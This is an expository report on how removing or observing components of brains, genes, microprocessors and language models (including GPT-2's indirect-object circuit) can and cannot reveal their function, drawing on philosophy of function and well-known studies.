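# Inferring Function from Structure in Complex Systems: What Removing or Observing a Component Can Show

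## What it means to infer a component's function

Researchers who study brains, cells, computer chips and artificial neural networks share a method for inferring what a part of a working system does. They disable the part and see what goes wrong. In this report, a component is any part that a researcher can single out, such as a transistor, a gene, a neuron or a region of the brain, and a removal is the act of disabling it. Neuroscientists call a removal a lesion, geneticists call it a knockout and AI researchers call it an ablation, but all of them want to explain how the system works when it is intact.

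When removing a component makes a behaviour fail, the hard step is working out what the component was for. A rat that runs a maze badly after brain surgery may have lost its memory of the maze, some of its sight, or its interest in the food at the far end, and you can't tell which from its running time alone.

### Where the method came from

Pierre Flourens, a French physiologist, made removal a systematic method in the 1820s. He cut away parts of the brains of pigeons and other animals and recorded what the animals could no longer do. Animals without a cerebellum still moved, but clumsily. He found no separate locations for different faculties within the cerebral hemispheres and concluded that the hemispheres act as a whole. In 1861 Paul Broca instead linked speech to a particular region, the left frontal lobe, after an autopsy showed damage there in a patient who had lost nearly all speech.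 *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) traces the reasoning from lesion to function back to Broca and Carl Wernicke, and notes that Wernicke already tied a region's function to its connections with distant regions.

In the late 1980s, geneticists learned to disable a chosen gene in mouse embryonic stem cells and breed mice that lack it.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, introduced the word "ablation" to the field in a 1975 tutorial on speech-understanding programs. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument that engineers often do not know how much each part of a system contributes, even when they built every part themselves. *How Evaluation Guides AI Research* (Cohen and Howe, 1988) added that removing a component is informative only if the system can still solve problems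 without it. Many programs of the time could not, so Cohen and Howe suggested replacing the component instead, for example by using a simple exhaustive search in place of a sophisticated control strategy.

Machine-learning researchers now use "ablation" for two different experiments. Often they train a network without a component, usually to justify a design choice. This tests whether a network can learn the task some other way. In the other experiment, which Hütten and colleagues model on neuroscience, researchers set weights to zero in a trained network. Only this second experiment gives direct evidence about how an existing network works.

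### Four claims that one sentence can hide

"This component does such-and-such" can mean any of the following:

1. Activity: the component is active during the behaviour.
2. Necessity: the behaviour fails without it.
3. Sufficiency: its activity is enough to produce the behaviour.
4. Role: it performs a stated operation which, together with what the components around it do, produces the behaviour.

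Suppose a couple buy a house with an electric garage door and find an unmarked box on the wall, wired to the motor. A light on the box comes on whenever the door opens. If they disconnect the box, the door stays shut. Pressing a test button on the box opens the door without the remote control. The couple have shown activity, necessity and sufficiency, but they still don't know what the box does. It might decode the signal from the remote control. It might be a relay, a switch that uses a weak current to turn on a strong one. Or it might be a safety device that blocks the motor when something stands in the doorway. All three fit what they have seen. To tell them apart, the couple would have to do something other than switch the box on and off, such as trying a neighbour's remote control or leaving a bin in the doorway.

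The garage example also shows a problem with claims of sufficiency, since the button opens the door only when the motor, the power supply and the rails are in order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. It recommends testing for this with activation patching. A researcher runs the network on an input that lacks the relevant information, replaces the component's activity with its activity on an input that has the information, and checks whether the behaviour appears. But the rest of the network keeps running throughout, so a positive result shows that the component is enough given everything else, which is much weaker than the definition.

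A second common mistake is to patch a set of components, see the output change, and call the set *the* mechanism for the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that such a result identifies only one way to change the behaviour. Patching other components might work as well, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the output would have failed without the patched ones.

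Necessity and sufficiency also depend on how well the system has to perform. *ApproxBrain* (2026) covers a simulated nervous system that produces walking. Earlier work had published a circuit of 148 neurons for it, a circuit being a set of connected components that together produce a given behaviour. The circuit was sufficient at the published tolerance, but none of the smaller versions tested, with 146 or 147 of its neurons, was sufficient. Each of its three interneurons, the cells that link other neurons, was necessary. A fourth interneuron brought the simulation closer to the original activity, but the task did not require it. With a stricter tolerance, that cell might well have counted as necessary too.

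Brain researchers once hoped to settle which regions a task depends on by using lesions to identify the necessary regions and brain scans to identify the sufficient ones. Genon and colleagues report that the field gave up this hope when it recognised that different brain systems can produce the same behaviour. Scans also can't show that a region is sufficient for a task, because they show only that its activity rises during the task.

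Even good interventions do not settle which role a component plays. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, examines experiments on the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, a brain structure that memory depends on. Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory marked the dentate gyrus cells that were active while mice explored a new place, then later switched those cells on while the mice were learning to fear a different place. When the mice returned to the first place, where nothing bad had happened to them, they froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the cells store the memory of that place. Mace counts at least six roles that fit the result. The cells might store the whole memory or part of it. They might instead hold an index to a memory stored in the cortex, in which case they would not store the memory themselves. They might keep similar memories apart, complete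 a memory from a fragment, or only adjust the activity of another structure that does one of these things.

On her account, researchers can't identify a component's role directly from the data. They start with a list of candidate roles, and an experiment can at best shorten it. Bernier and colleagues (2017) later shortened the list a little for the dentate gyrus by switching it off in mice at different stages of the fear test. Mice needed it to form the memory but not in the first tests of recall. An effect on recall appeared only after the researchers changed the task by adding a second, similar place, which mice with an inactive dentate gyrus confused with the first.

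### Two senses of "function"

Behind the experimental difficulty there is a difficulty about the word. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, ties a component's function to an explanation of something that the whole system can do. His model is an assembly line. Each worker can do any number of things, but his function on the line is whichever one we cite when we explain how the line turns out its product. In slightly simplified form the definition runs:

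> *x* has the function of doing φ in a system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of how *s* does ψ, if and only if *x* can do φ in *s* and *A* correctly explains how *s* does ψ partly by citing *x*'s ability to do φ.

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Only the pumping helps explain how the body transports oxygen, so relative to an analysis of oxygen transport, the heart's function is to pump. A question about a component's function has no answer unless we specify which capacity of the whole system we are trying to explain.

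One objection is that this account counts too many effects as functions. The heart contributes to the overall noise of the circulation, so making noise would be one of its functions. Cummins replies that such an analysis explains very little. An analysis is useful when the parts do simpler things than the whole, and different kinds of things, so that much of the explanation lies in how they are organised. He admits that this is a matter of degree.

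He also argues against equating function with necessity. The function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, but his blood would stay clean without it as long as the right kidney worked. Someone who removed the left kidney from one patient after another and found their blood still clean would be wrong to conclude that the left kidney had no function.

The other sense of "function" is historical. The function of a trait is the effect for which selection kept it. Hearts pump and make a thumping sound, but animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), called these "proper functions". Cummins denied that what a heart does could explain why vertebrates have hearts. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* argues that it can, even for structures that evolved. This seems right if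 the explanation refers to past hearts, whose pumping helped their owners leave descendants. The historical sense also allows for malfunction. A failing heart that can no longer pump still has pumping as its proper function, whereas on Cummins's 1975 definition a thing has only the functions it is able to perform. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, disputes that physiologists use Cummins's original notion even when they explain how a body operates from moment to moment.

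Training gives an artificial network a history similar to an evolutionary one. It repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical settings to reduce errors. A component's "trained" function would then be the effect through which the component reduced those errors. This is only an analogy, because training usually changes a single network rather than selecting among a population of networks.

Removing, stimulating or patching a component tests the system as it is now. Combined with an analysis of the whole system, these interventions can support a claim about function in Cummins's sense, while a recording of activity alone can only suggest one. None of these methods can establish function in the historical sense, which concerns why the component is there. Cummins imagines a stone that fell by accident onto a mosaic floor and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. Without the stone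 they could no longer tell the time, but it would still be false that the stone is there to tell the time. For evidence about a component's history, biologists can compare related species or breed populations under changed conditions. AI researchers can get more direct evidence by saving copies of a network during training and checking when a component's effect first appears.

### What is inside a language model

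An artificial neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Units at the same stage of the calculation form a layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers. For every token position it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Some of those components are blocks of neurons. Others are attention heads, 12 to a layer, which carry information from one position to another. At a given position a head assigns a share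 of "attention" to that token and each earlier one, then adds to the stream a transformed mixture of what it finds at those positions. If *x*ᵢ is the stream on entering layer *i* and *h*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th head in that layer, the heads change the stream to

$$x_i + \sum_{j=1}^{12} h_{i,j}(x_i)$$

and the layer's neurons then make their own addition. Because everything arrives by addition, a researcher can isolate what one head contributes and replace it. Heads in later layers take that contribution as part of their input, though, so a head can affect the output directly or by way of other heads.

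At the end, the model turns the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their tokens' probabilities.

### The indirect object identification task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these ideas to work out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object. Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences it averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and the model preferred that name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of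 79.7% for the same model and task, but accuracy depends on the prompts and the scoring rule, so the two percentages are not comparable.

To remove a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with the head's average output over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information but removes the information about who is who. Setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the head's usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues also used path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes a head's activity only along chosen routes. This separates the head's direct effect on the model's output from its effects through other heads.

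The researchers worked backwards from the model's output. Three Name Mover Heads, active at the final "to", put most of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction. Attention alone would show only that the heads were active, so the researchers tested the copying separately to get evidence of the heads' role. They put names through the part of each head that determines its output, and the same name came out among the top five candidates over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

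The Name Movers favour Mary over John because of four S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for the subject, John), which are also active at the final "to". These heads attend to the second "John" and add a signal that steers the Name Movers away from that name. When the researchers patched the S-Inhibition Heads, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John". The signal carries both the name and its earlier position, and the position has the larger effect.

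The position comes from heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate Token Heads attend from there back to the first "John". Induction Heads attend to the word just after it, "and", which they can find because Previous Token Heads have copied information about "John" onto that word. Wang and colleagues say they did not finish checking the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads.

There are also two Negative Name Mover Heads, which attend to names as the Name Movers do but lower the score of the name they attend to. This makes the model worse at picking Mary. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If so, they have a function in the historical sense, but an experiment on this task alone would show only interference.

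The published circuit contains 26 heads, including a group of backup heads that take over when the Name Movers are disabled. With every head outside the circuit removed, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's score. But it matched the model much less well when the researchers knocked out further heads, so a high score was weak evidence that they had found everything the model uses. All these tests also left the blocks of neurons running, and without the blocks after the first layer, the model could not do the task.

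## The radio argument and the microprocessor experiment

Richard Gregory, a British psychologist, used a radio to explain why removals mislead. Removing a part may make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean the part was a howl suppressor. He published this argument in *The brain as an engineering problem* (1961) and repeated the example decades later in an interview for Web of Stories. In the interview, he complained that many neurologists reason this way. When a patient loses part of the brain and a new symptom appears, they conclude that the lost part had been suppressing the symptom.

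Gregory answered that a radio with a part missing is a different machine, and that this new machine produces the howl. Its remaining parts work under different conditions, so they may behave differently.

Basic electronics shows how that can happen. Suppose a radio's amplifier multiplies a signal by *A*, and a small fraction β of the output leaks back and adds to the input. The overall amplification is then

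$$\frac{A}{1 - A\beta}$$

as long as *A*β stays below 1. With *A* = 100 and β = 0.005, *A*β is 0.5 and the radio amplifies 200 times. Now take out a resistor that limits one stage of the amplifier, so that *A* rises to 250. *A*β becomes 1.25, the signal grows on every trip round the loop, and the loudspeaker howls. The resistor's role was to set how much one stage amplifies. The howl depends just as much on the leak, and better shielding would stop it with the resistor still missing. Any other removal that pushes *A*β past 1 will also make the radio howl, wherever in the radio the part happens to sit.

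The neuroscientist Charles Gross told his students a harsher version, which one of them recalls in *What do neural nets and quantum theory tell us about mind*. In it, researchers buy a thousand radios. They pull a tube out of one, hear a whine and call the tube "the whine center". They throw that radio away, pull a capacitor out of the next, hear a scratching noise and call the capacitor "the scratch center". Eventually they have a map of these centers and believe they understand the radio.

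Gregory accepted that brains have specialised regions, with vision, very broadly, in one place and memory in another. He rejected working out what each piece does by cutting it out, and he thought brain scans raised the same difficulty. He still thought that a system of interacting parts could be analysed. In the 1961 chapter he criticised the Gestalt psychologists, who held that a whole has properties its parts lack, because their talk of "organic unities" discouraged further analysis.

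His argument shows that a symptom alone isn't enough to identify a component's function, but symptoms can still be useful evidence. A radio engineer who hears a howl will look for feedback, and will probably find it, because she knows how amplifiers work and has a diagram of this one.

### Lazebnik's radio

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, imagined people trying to fix a radio with neither the knowledge nor the diagram they needed. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. By the time he wrote *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), his field was producing about 10,000 papers a year, and he thought it had stalled, with many papers contradicting one another or offering little more than description.

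The biologists in his essay obtain many identical radios. They sort the parts by appearance, remove them one at a time, and shoot metal particles at the radios to see which damage causes which fault. They soon find the Most Important Component, and others find a Really Important Component. In Mapping Ignorance's retelling, *Biologists can´t understand biology*, hundreds of articles then show that one or the other is essential, depending on the radio. Eventually someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two matters, and the switch becomes the Undoubtedly Most Important Component.

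An engineer might recognise a radio with two aerials, each for a different kind of broadcast, and a switch between them. The experiments in the story could all be sound, and the claims about which parts are essential could all be true of the radios tested, without anyone noticing that a radio receives broadcasts.

With all this information the biologists could repair a radio in some simple cases. But, as the blog post *can biologist fix radio* (2010) stresses in its summary of the essay, their approach doesn't work for tunable components. A radio picks out a station with a coil and a capacitor, which together respond most strongly at the frequency

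$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}}$$

where *L* measures the coil and *C* the capacitor. Quadruple *C* and the frequency halves. A radio whose capacitor has drifted to the wrong value may receive nothing at all, even though every part is present and looks normal. Removing the capacitor from a healthy radio would have shown that it was essential, which is no help here.

Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a formal, quantitative language like the one engineers use for circuits. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) describes the purpose as reducing ambiguity and making clear predictions that an experiment could prove wrong. For example, anyone who knows *L* and *C* can use the formula above to calculate what a change will do before making it. An arrow in a biology paper, meaning that one protein activates another, usually doesn't give enough information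 for such a calculation.

A better language helps people state a hypothesis precisely, but they still have to come up with the hypothesis. A complete diagram may not be enough for that.

### A chip as the experimental animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system for which they had the complete diagram. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A virtually identical chip ran the Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had earlier dissolved the 6502's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out from the images how 3,510 transistors connect. Each transistor is a switch that lets one electrical signal control whether another passes. The team's simulator reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage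 on every wire.

Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They studied only the first ten seconds after each game started, because the simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no working joystick.

They could also judge a method by whether it led towards the correct description of the chip, because engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that the instruction needs. For an addition, these might be two registers, which each store a number, and the arithmetic logic unit, which adds the numbers. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a handful of transistors.

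### No transistor for Donkey Kong

In the removal experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. This made no difference to any game for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three for 1,560. The other 385 or so affected only some of the games. The paper reports that 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped one, but these counts add up to 386, one more than the number of transistors left.

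The transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong carry out simple operations, such as addition, for whatever program is running. The game itself is a list of instructions in a memory outside the processor. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that these were Donkey Kong transistors, which Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

A fault in a general-purpose part can stop only one game. Suppose a stuck transistor makes an adder lose the carry from its lower four bits to its upper four. The chip still gets 5 + 6 right, since 11 fits into four bits, but it returns 2 instead of 18 for 9 + 9, because the lost carry was worth 16. If Donkey Kong needs a carry like that before its first frame and the other two games don't, the transistor will look necessary only for Donkey Kong. If the games run for another minute, Pitfall may need one too.

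In the terms of the garage-door example, the experiment showed that some transistors were necessary but not what role they played. Even that result covers only three programs, the moments before the first picture, and transistors stuck on. Testing transistors stuck off might well give a different list of necessary ones. Some of the 1,565 transistors that made no difference may do work that these games don't need so early, and others may cause mistakes that don't stop a picture from appearing.

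Jonas and Kording also considered removing larger pieces. Disabling the console's entire graphics chip might show roughly where the graphics come from, but they thought knowing where something happens is only the very beginning of understanding it.

### Looking without breaking anything

Jonas and Kording's other analyses left the chip intact. They used an algorithm they had developed for brain wiring to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types, based on what each transistor connects to and how far away those connections are. The types made sense to people who knew the chip. One contained transistors that hold a value between ticks of the clock, two consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, and another controlled transfers between the registers and a shared set of wires. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The algorithm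 had grouped the transistors by their place in the wiring, and the groups didn't explain how the chip runs a program.

Jonas and Kording next plotted tuning curves, which for a neuron show how often it fires in response to different stimuli. They counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a firing and plotted the rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn in Space Invaders. For a few transistors, the rate depended strongly on brightness, sometimes peaking at a single level and sometimes following a more complicated pattern. The paper displays five of these transistors, and none is directly involved in setting the brightness of a pixel. Their switching was probably related to brightness because both their activity and the picture on the screen differed between stages of the game.

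They then looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch at the same time. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination across the group in real neurons, and often take it as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip's transistors produce this pattern through very simple interactions, so we can't infer much from the pattern about which kind of interaction causes it.

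Averaging the activity over patches of the chip, much as an electrode picks up the combined signal of many cells, produced rhythms that differed between patches. Power fell off with frequency roughly as it does in brain recordings. Some researchers take this pattern in the brain as a sign that it organises itself to sit at a critical point between order and disorder, an explanation that would be hard to apply to a processor. The chip's activity is periodic, but the particular frequencies are side effects of its calculations and reveal little about where information goes.

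To trace influence between patches, Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, a test of prediction. One model predicts a signal *Y* from its own past, with errors *e*₁. A second model also uses the past of another signal, *X*, and makes errors *e*₂. A common measure of the improvement is

$$F_{X \to Y} = \ln \frac{\operatorname{var}(e_1)}{\operatorname{var}(e_2)}$$

which is zero if *X* adds nothing. The version they used also takes account of the other patches. It came closer to the truth than most of their methods. It correctly linked the instruction decoder to the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and the registers to the accumulator, the register where results of arithmetic go. But in Pitfall it found no influence from the accumulator back to the other registers, although there is one. Someone without the engineers' diagram could not have told the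 correct arrows from the missing ones.

The last method used every transistor at once. Put the activity in a table *X*, with one row per transistor and one column per time step. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers in them, that minimise

$$\lVert X - WH \rVert^2$$

Here *H* contains a few patterns over time, and *W* records how strongly each transistor takes part in each pattern. Jonas and Kording used six patterns, the number that gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 known signals. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method deserves credit for finding these real features of the chip. But the researchers could recognise them only because they already knew what the 25 signals were for, and identifying a clock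 signal shows when operations happen on the chip, not what they are.

### Does the result carry over to brains?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some of the audience said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* collected some of the reactions. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper openly expressed what most thoughtful people already believed. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", because brains vary in their responses, have many spare circuits, rewire themselves as they learn, and don't separate software from hardware.

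Jonas and Kording concede most of these differences and say that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But several of the differences make the brain harder to analyse. If another circuit can take over after a lesion, we learn less from the lesion than we would in a chip, and random variation doesn't make recordings any easier to interpret. The chip is also small, entirely predictable and open to any experiment. If a method fails under those conditions, we need a specific reason to expect it to work in a brain.

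Sejnowski's point about software does identify a relevant difference between the chip and the brain, at least for removals. No transistor could have been specialised for Donkey Kong, because the game wasn't in the chip. But learning changes an animal's brain, so some neurons could in principle be specialised for one learned behaviour. The paper says that specialisation in a large mammalian brain far exceeds anything in the processor. An artificial network resembles the brain in this respect, since it stores what it learns in its weights, and researchers have since carried out removals on a network trained to play a video game. The chip experiment therefore shows that removing a part can affect one behaviour even when the part has no special connection to it. Testing three games on a general-purpose processor can't show how often that happens in brains.

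Tyler Benster adds another difference in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary published by Stanford's neuroscience institute. He writes that lesions in a computer either crash it or leave it running, whereas lesions in a brain tend to change behaviour subtly. He cites work by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues, who used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae. Some of the effects were expected, but after damage to an area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often. Benster is right about the fish, but the contrast partly reflects how Jonas and Kording measured effects. They recorded only whether the first frame appeared, so a subtle change in the picture would have counted as no effect. Gregory's argument also applies to the fish, since more frequent swimming after a lesion doesn't mean that the function of the lost cells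 was to suppress swimming.

### What might have found the adder

Jonas and Kording describe how their removals could have been more informative. If the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step, a removal that spoiled the answer would have been much easier to interpret than one that stopped a game. Removing transistors that every instruction needs would still have spoiled the answer, so the researchers would also have had to run a different instruction for comparison. Such programs may be possible on the chip, but finding a behaviour that uses only one operation of the brain is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

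Benster proposes working upwards from the parts. Varying the voltages on one transistor shows that it is a switch, and doing the same with a few transistors reveals the logic gates. The experimenter then puts a small circuit into every possible state and records the output. This would certainly work for a one-bit adder, which has two digits and a carry as inputs and therefore only eight cases. An eight-bit adder has 2¹⁷, or 131,072, which a simulator can still test easily. But the processor's registers hold more than 50 bits, which makes over a thousand trillion states, not counting memory. So the experimenter has to know where one module ends and the next begins before testing it. Benster recognizes that this is a difficulty for studying the brain, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

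*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the chip study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which computations. This criticism is fair but limited. Jonas and Kording agree that someone who knew the chip had adders could search for them. They knew this themselves, but set it aside to test whether standard methods would lead them to it. The straw-man charge has some force, since a good neuroscientist brings hypotheses to an experiment rather than running every analysis on the data. However, hypotheses about the brain rest largely on results from these same methods.

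Another, more practical objection to the exercise is that people can change a system usefully without understanding it. A repairer can swap parts until the radio plays. The list of 1,560 transistors would help a manufacturer who wanted to know which faults stop a console from starting, and he wouldn't need to know what any transistor computes. This is a problem for Lazebnik, whose test of understanding was whether you can fix the system. *A Minimal Intervention Definition* still ties understanding to intervention but sets a harder test, which is to find a minimal set of changes that gives the circuit a desired behaviour. An exhaustive search could pass that test too, so the test is convincing only if it also limits trial and error.

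Jonas and Kording also proposed testing methods on systems that people already understand. On his project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explains that neuroscientists can't tell whether an algorithm is any good without the data, and can't tell whether the data are worth collecting without a good algorithm. Testing on a chip avoids this problem because the right answer is known in advance. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) applies the idea to research on tinnitus, a ringing in the ears with no outside source, and suggests that even trivial systems could serve as tests. Passing such a test would be encouraging, but a method could learn to find a chip's adders because engineers lay out chips in tidy modules, and evolution may not have organized the brain that way.

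## Why a wiring diagram does not fix what a system does

Jonas and Kording could simulate the 6502 from its complete wiring diagram because they also knew what a transistor does with the signals it receives. People who map brains usually lack that second kind of knowledge. Their map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which. To calculate what the neurons will do next, you need several other things, and an equation makes it easy to see what they are. In a simplified network that moves forward in steps, the activity of unit *i* at the next step is

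$$x_i(t+1) = f_i\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + u_i(t)\Big)$$

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*, positive if *j* excites *i* and negative if *j* inhibits it. The input *u*ᵢ comes from outside the network, and the function *f*ᵢ describes how unit *i* responds to its total input.

A bare wiring diagram shows only which weights aren't zero, not their signs or sizes or how any unit responds. Neurons differ a lot in how they respond. After a spell of inhibition, one may fire a short burst and stop while another keeps firing until something inhibits it again. Chemical modulators can also change many weights and responses at once while every connection stays where it was. The system's next step always depends on its current activity and input as well. The wiring of an adult *C. elegans* worm is fixed, as *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to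 Biological Network Organization* points out, but the activity of its neurons keeps changing.

Modern connectomes fill some of these gaps. The number of synapses between two neurons roughly indicates the connection's strength, and maps of the fly's nervous system now label each neuron's transmitter, which usually indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets. Connectomes still don't show how each neuron responds or which modulators are present.

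### A loop of two units

Take two units, A and B, that connect to each other and to nothing else. Each passes on its total input unchanged if the total lies between −1 and 1, and cuts off anything beyond that. If *a* is the weight from B to A and *b* is the weight from A to B, then

$$A_{t+1} = f(a B_t), \qquad B_{t+1} = f(b A_t)$$

As long as the activity is small, the loop multiplies it by *ab* every two steps. Here is what happens if both units start at 0.1:

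| *a* | *b* | Activity of A, step by step | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1, 1, 1 … | holds a memory |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 … | forgets |
| 2 | −2 | 0.1, 0.2, −0.4, −0.8, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 … | oscillates |

The loop in the top row counts as a memory because its final state depends on how it started. If both units start at −0.1, they end up at −1, so an observer can later tell the direction of the initial nudge. A steady input of 3 to unit A would push both units to 1 regardless of their earlier state, and the loop would store nothing. Without that input, the same two weights produce an oscillation if A starts at 0.1 and B at −0.1.

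What the circuit does also depends on timing. The oscillation in the bottom row lasts because each signal takes a full step to arrive. If the units adjusted smoothly and without delay, the activity would swing briefly and then settle at zero. The same diagram of two units and two arrows can therefore describe a memory, an oscillator or a circuit whose activity soon dies out.

The diagram does rule out some behaviors. If we delete either arrow, all activity stops within two steps of the last input, whatever the weight of the remaining arrow, so the system cannot store a memory or sustain a rhythm.

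Such a loop can behave in even more ways when it is made of real neurons. In leeches, pairs of neurons that inhibit each other help time the heartbeat. Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012), in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, simulated such a pair with about 10.3 million combinations of eight settings for the cells and their synapses. They sorted the results into ten kinds of activity, including silent pairs and pairs whose two cells behaved differently, although both connections were inhibitory.

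### Twenty million lobster circuits

Very different settings can also produce the same behaviour, which biologists call degeneracy. This makes it harder to infer the mechanism from the behaviour.

The best-known demonstration comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons (PD, LP and PY) fire one after another. The circuit has few neurons, biologists know how they connect, and its output is easy to recognise.

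Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a model of the pyloric circuit with one neuron for each group and seven inhibitory synapses. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to a level that almost completely determines the receiving cell's voltage. The model neurons came in five versions of PD, which sets the pace, five of LP and six of PY. These options combine into 5⁶ × 6⁴, or 20,250,000, networks, and they simulated all of them.

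Most of the networks failed. Their cells fell silent, fired without pause, skipped cycles or fired in the wrong order. In one set of examples, Prinz and colleagues kept every synaptic strength fixed and changed only the neurons, and the output ranged from two silent cells to a normal three-part rhythm. So even a diagram showing the sign and strength of every connection would not have been enough to predict the behaviour.

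Still, 4,047,375 networks, or 20%, fired in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each cycle and each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. On all 15 features, 452,516 networks, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the range of the real animals. These networks had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero, so some networks worked without each of those six. A synapse that is useless in one lobster might therefore be essential in another that behaves the same way, and removing it from one animal would be a poor guide to what it does in others.

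The synapse from LP to PY was the exception. Its strength exceeded 3 nanosiemens, near the bottom of the tested range, in only 0.1% of the matching networks, and it is weak in real animals too. The speed of the rhythm also depended largely on which version of the pacemaker neuron a network had. The researchers could therefore identify which settings matter, but only because they could vary all of them and already knew what behaviour to look for. The real range may be narrower than the model suggests. Prinz and colleagues note that a lobster's circuit has to work under many different modulators, which could rule out some of the matching networks.

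More recently, researchers in the same laboratory produced 100 models with similar rhythms but very different cell and synapse settings (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*). They then changed the settings at random, by up to 100%, and checked how often the rhythm survived. In all 100 models, it survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own electrical properties, which don't appear in a wiring diagram. The comparison isn't quite even, since they changed 27 cell properties at a time but only seven synapses.

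Looking at settings one by one, such as the size of each current in a neuron, doesn't help much because their effects depend on each other. A sodium current helps a neuron fire, and a potassium current ends each spike. In one example, the sodium current shrank in two cells. The first cell stopped firing because its potassium current grew, while the second kept firing because its potassium current shrank even more than its sodium current.

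The same variety appears in much simpler models of this circuit. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), the model circuits all had similar timing, but seven of their 15 settings spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

### One gene circuit, several jobs

Genes also form circuits, because some of them code for proteins that switch other genes on or off. In maps of these circuits, biologists look for motifs, small wiring patterns that occur more often than they would in a randomly rewired network. Many hoped that each motif would have a characteristic function, much as a logic gate does.

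Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, tested this idea on the bi-fan, in which two regulators each control the same two genes. It is one of the most common patterns in the gene networks of baker's yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. They modelled the reactions with about 30 differential equations and gave every version of the bi-fan the same reaction rates. With steady inputs, one version passed its two inputs through to its two outputs. In another, one of the genes became active only when both regulators were present (an AND gate). In a third, either regulator was enough to activate the gene (an OR gate).

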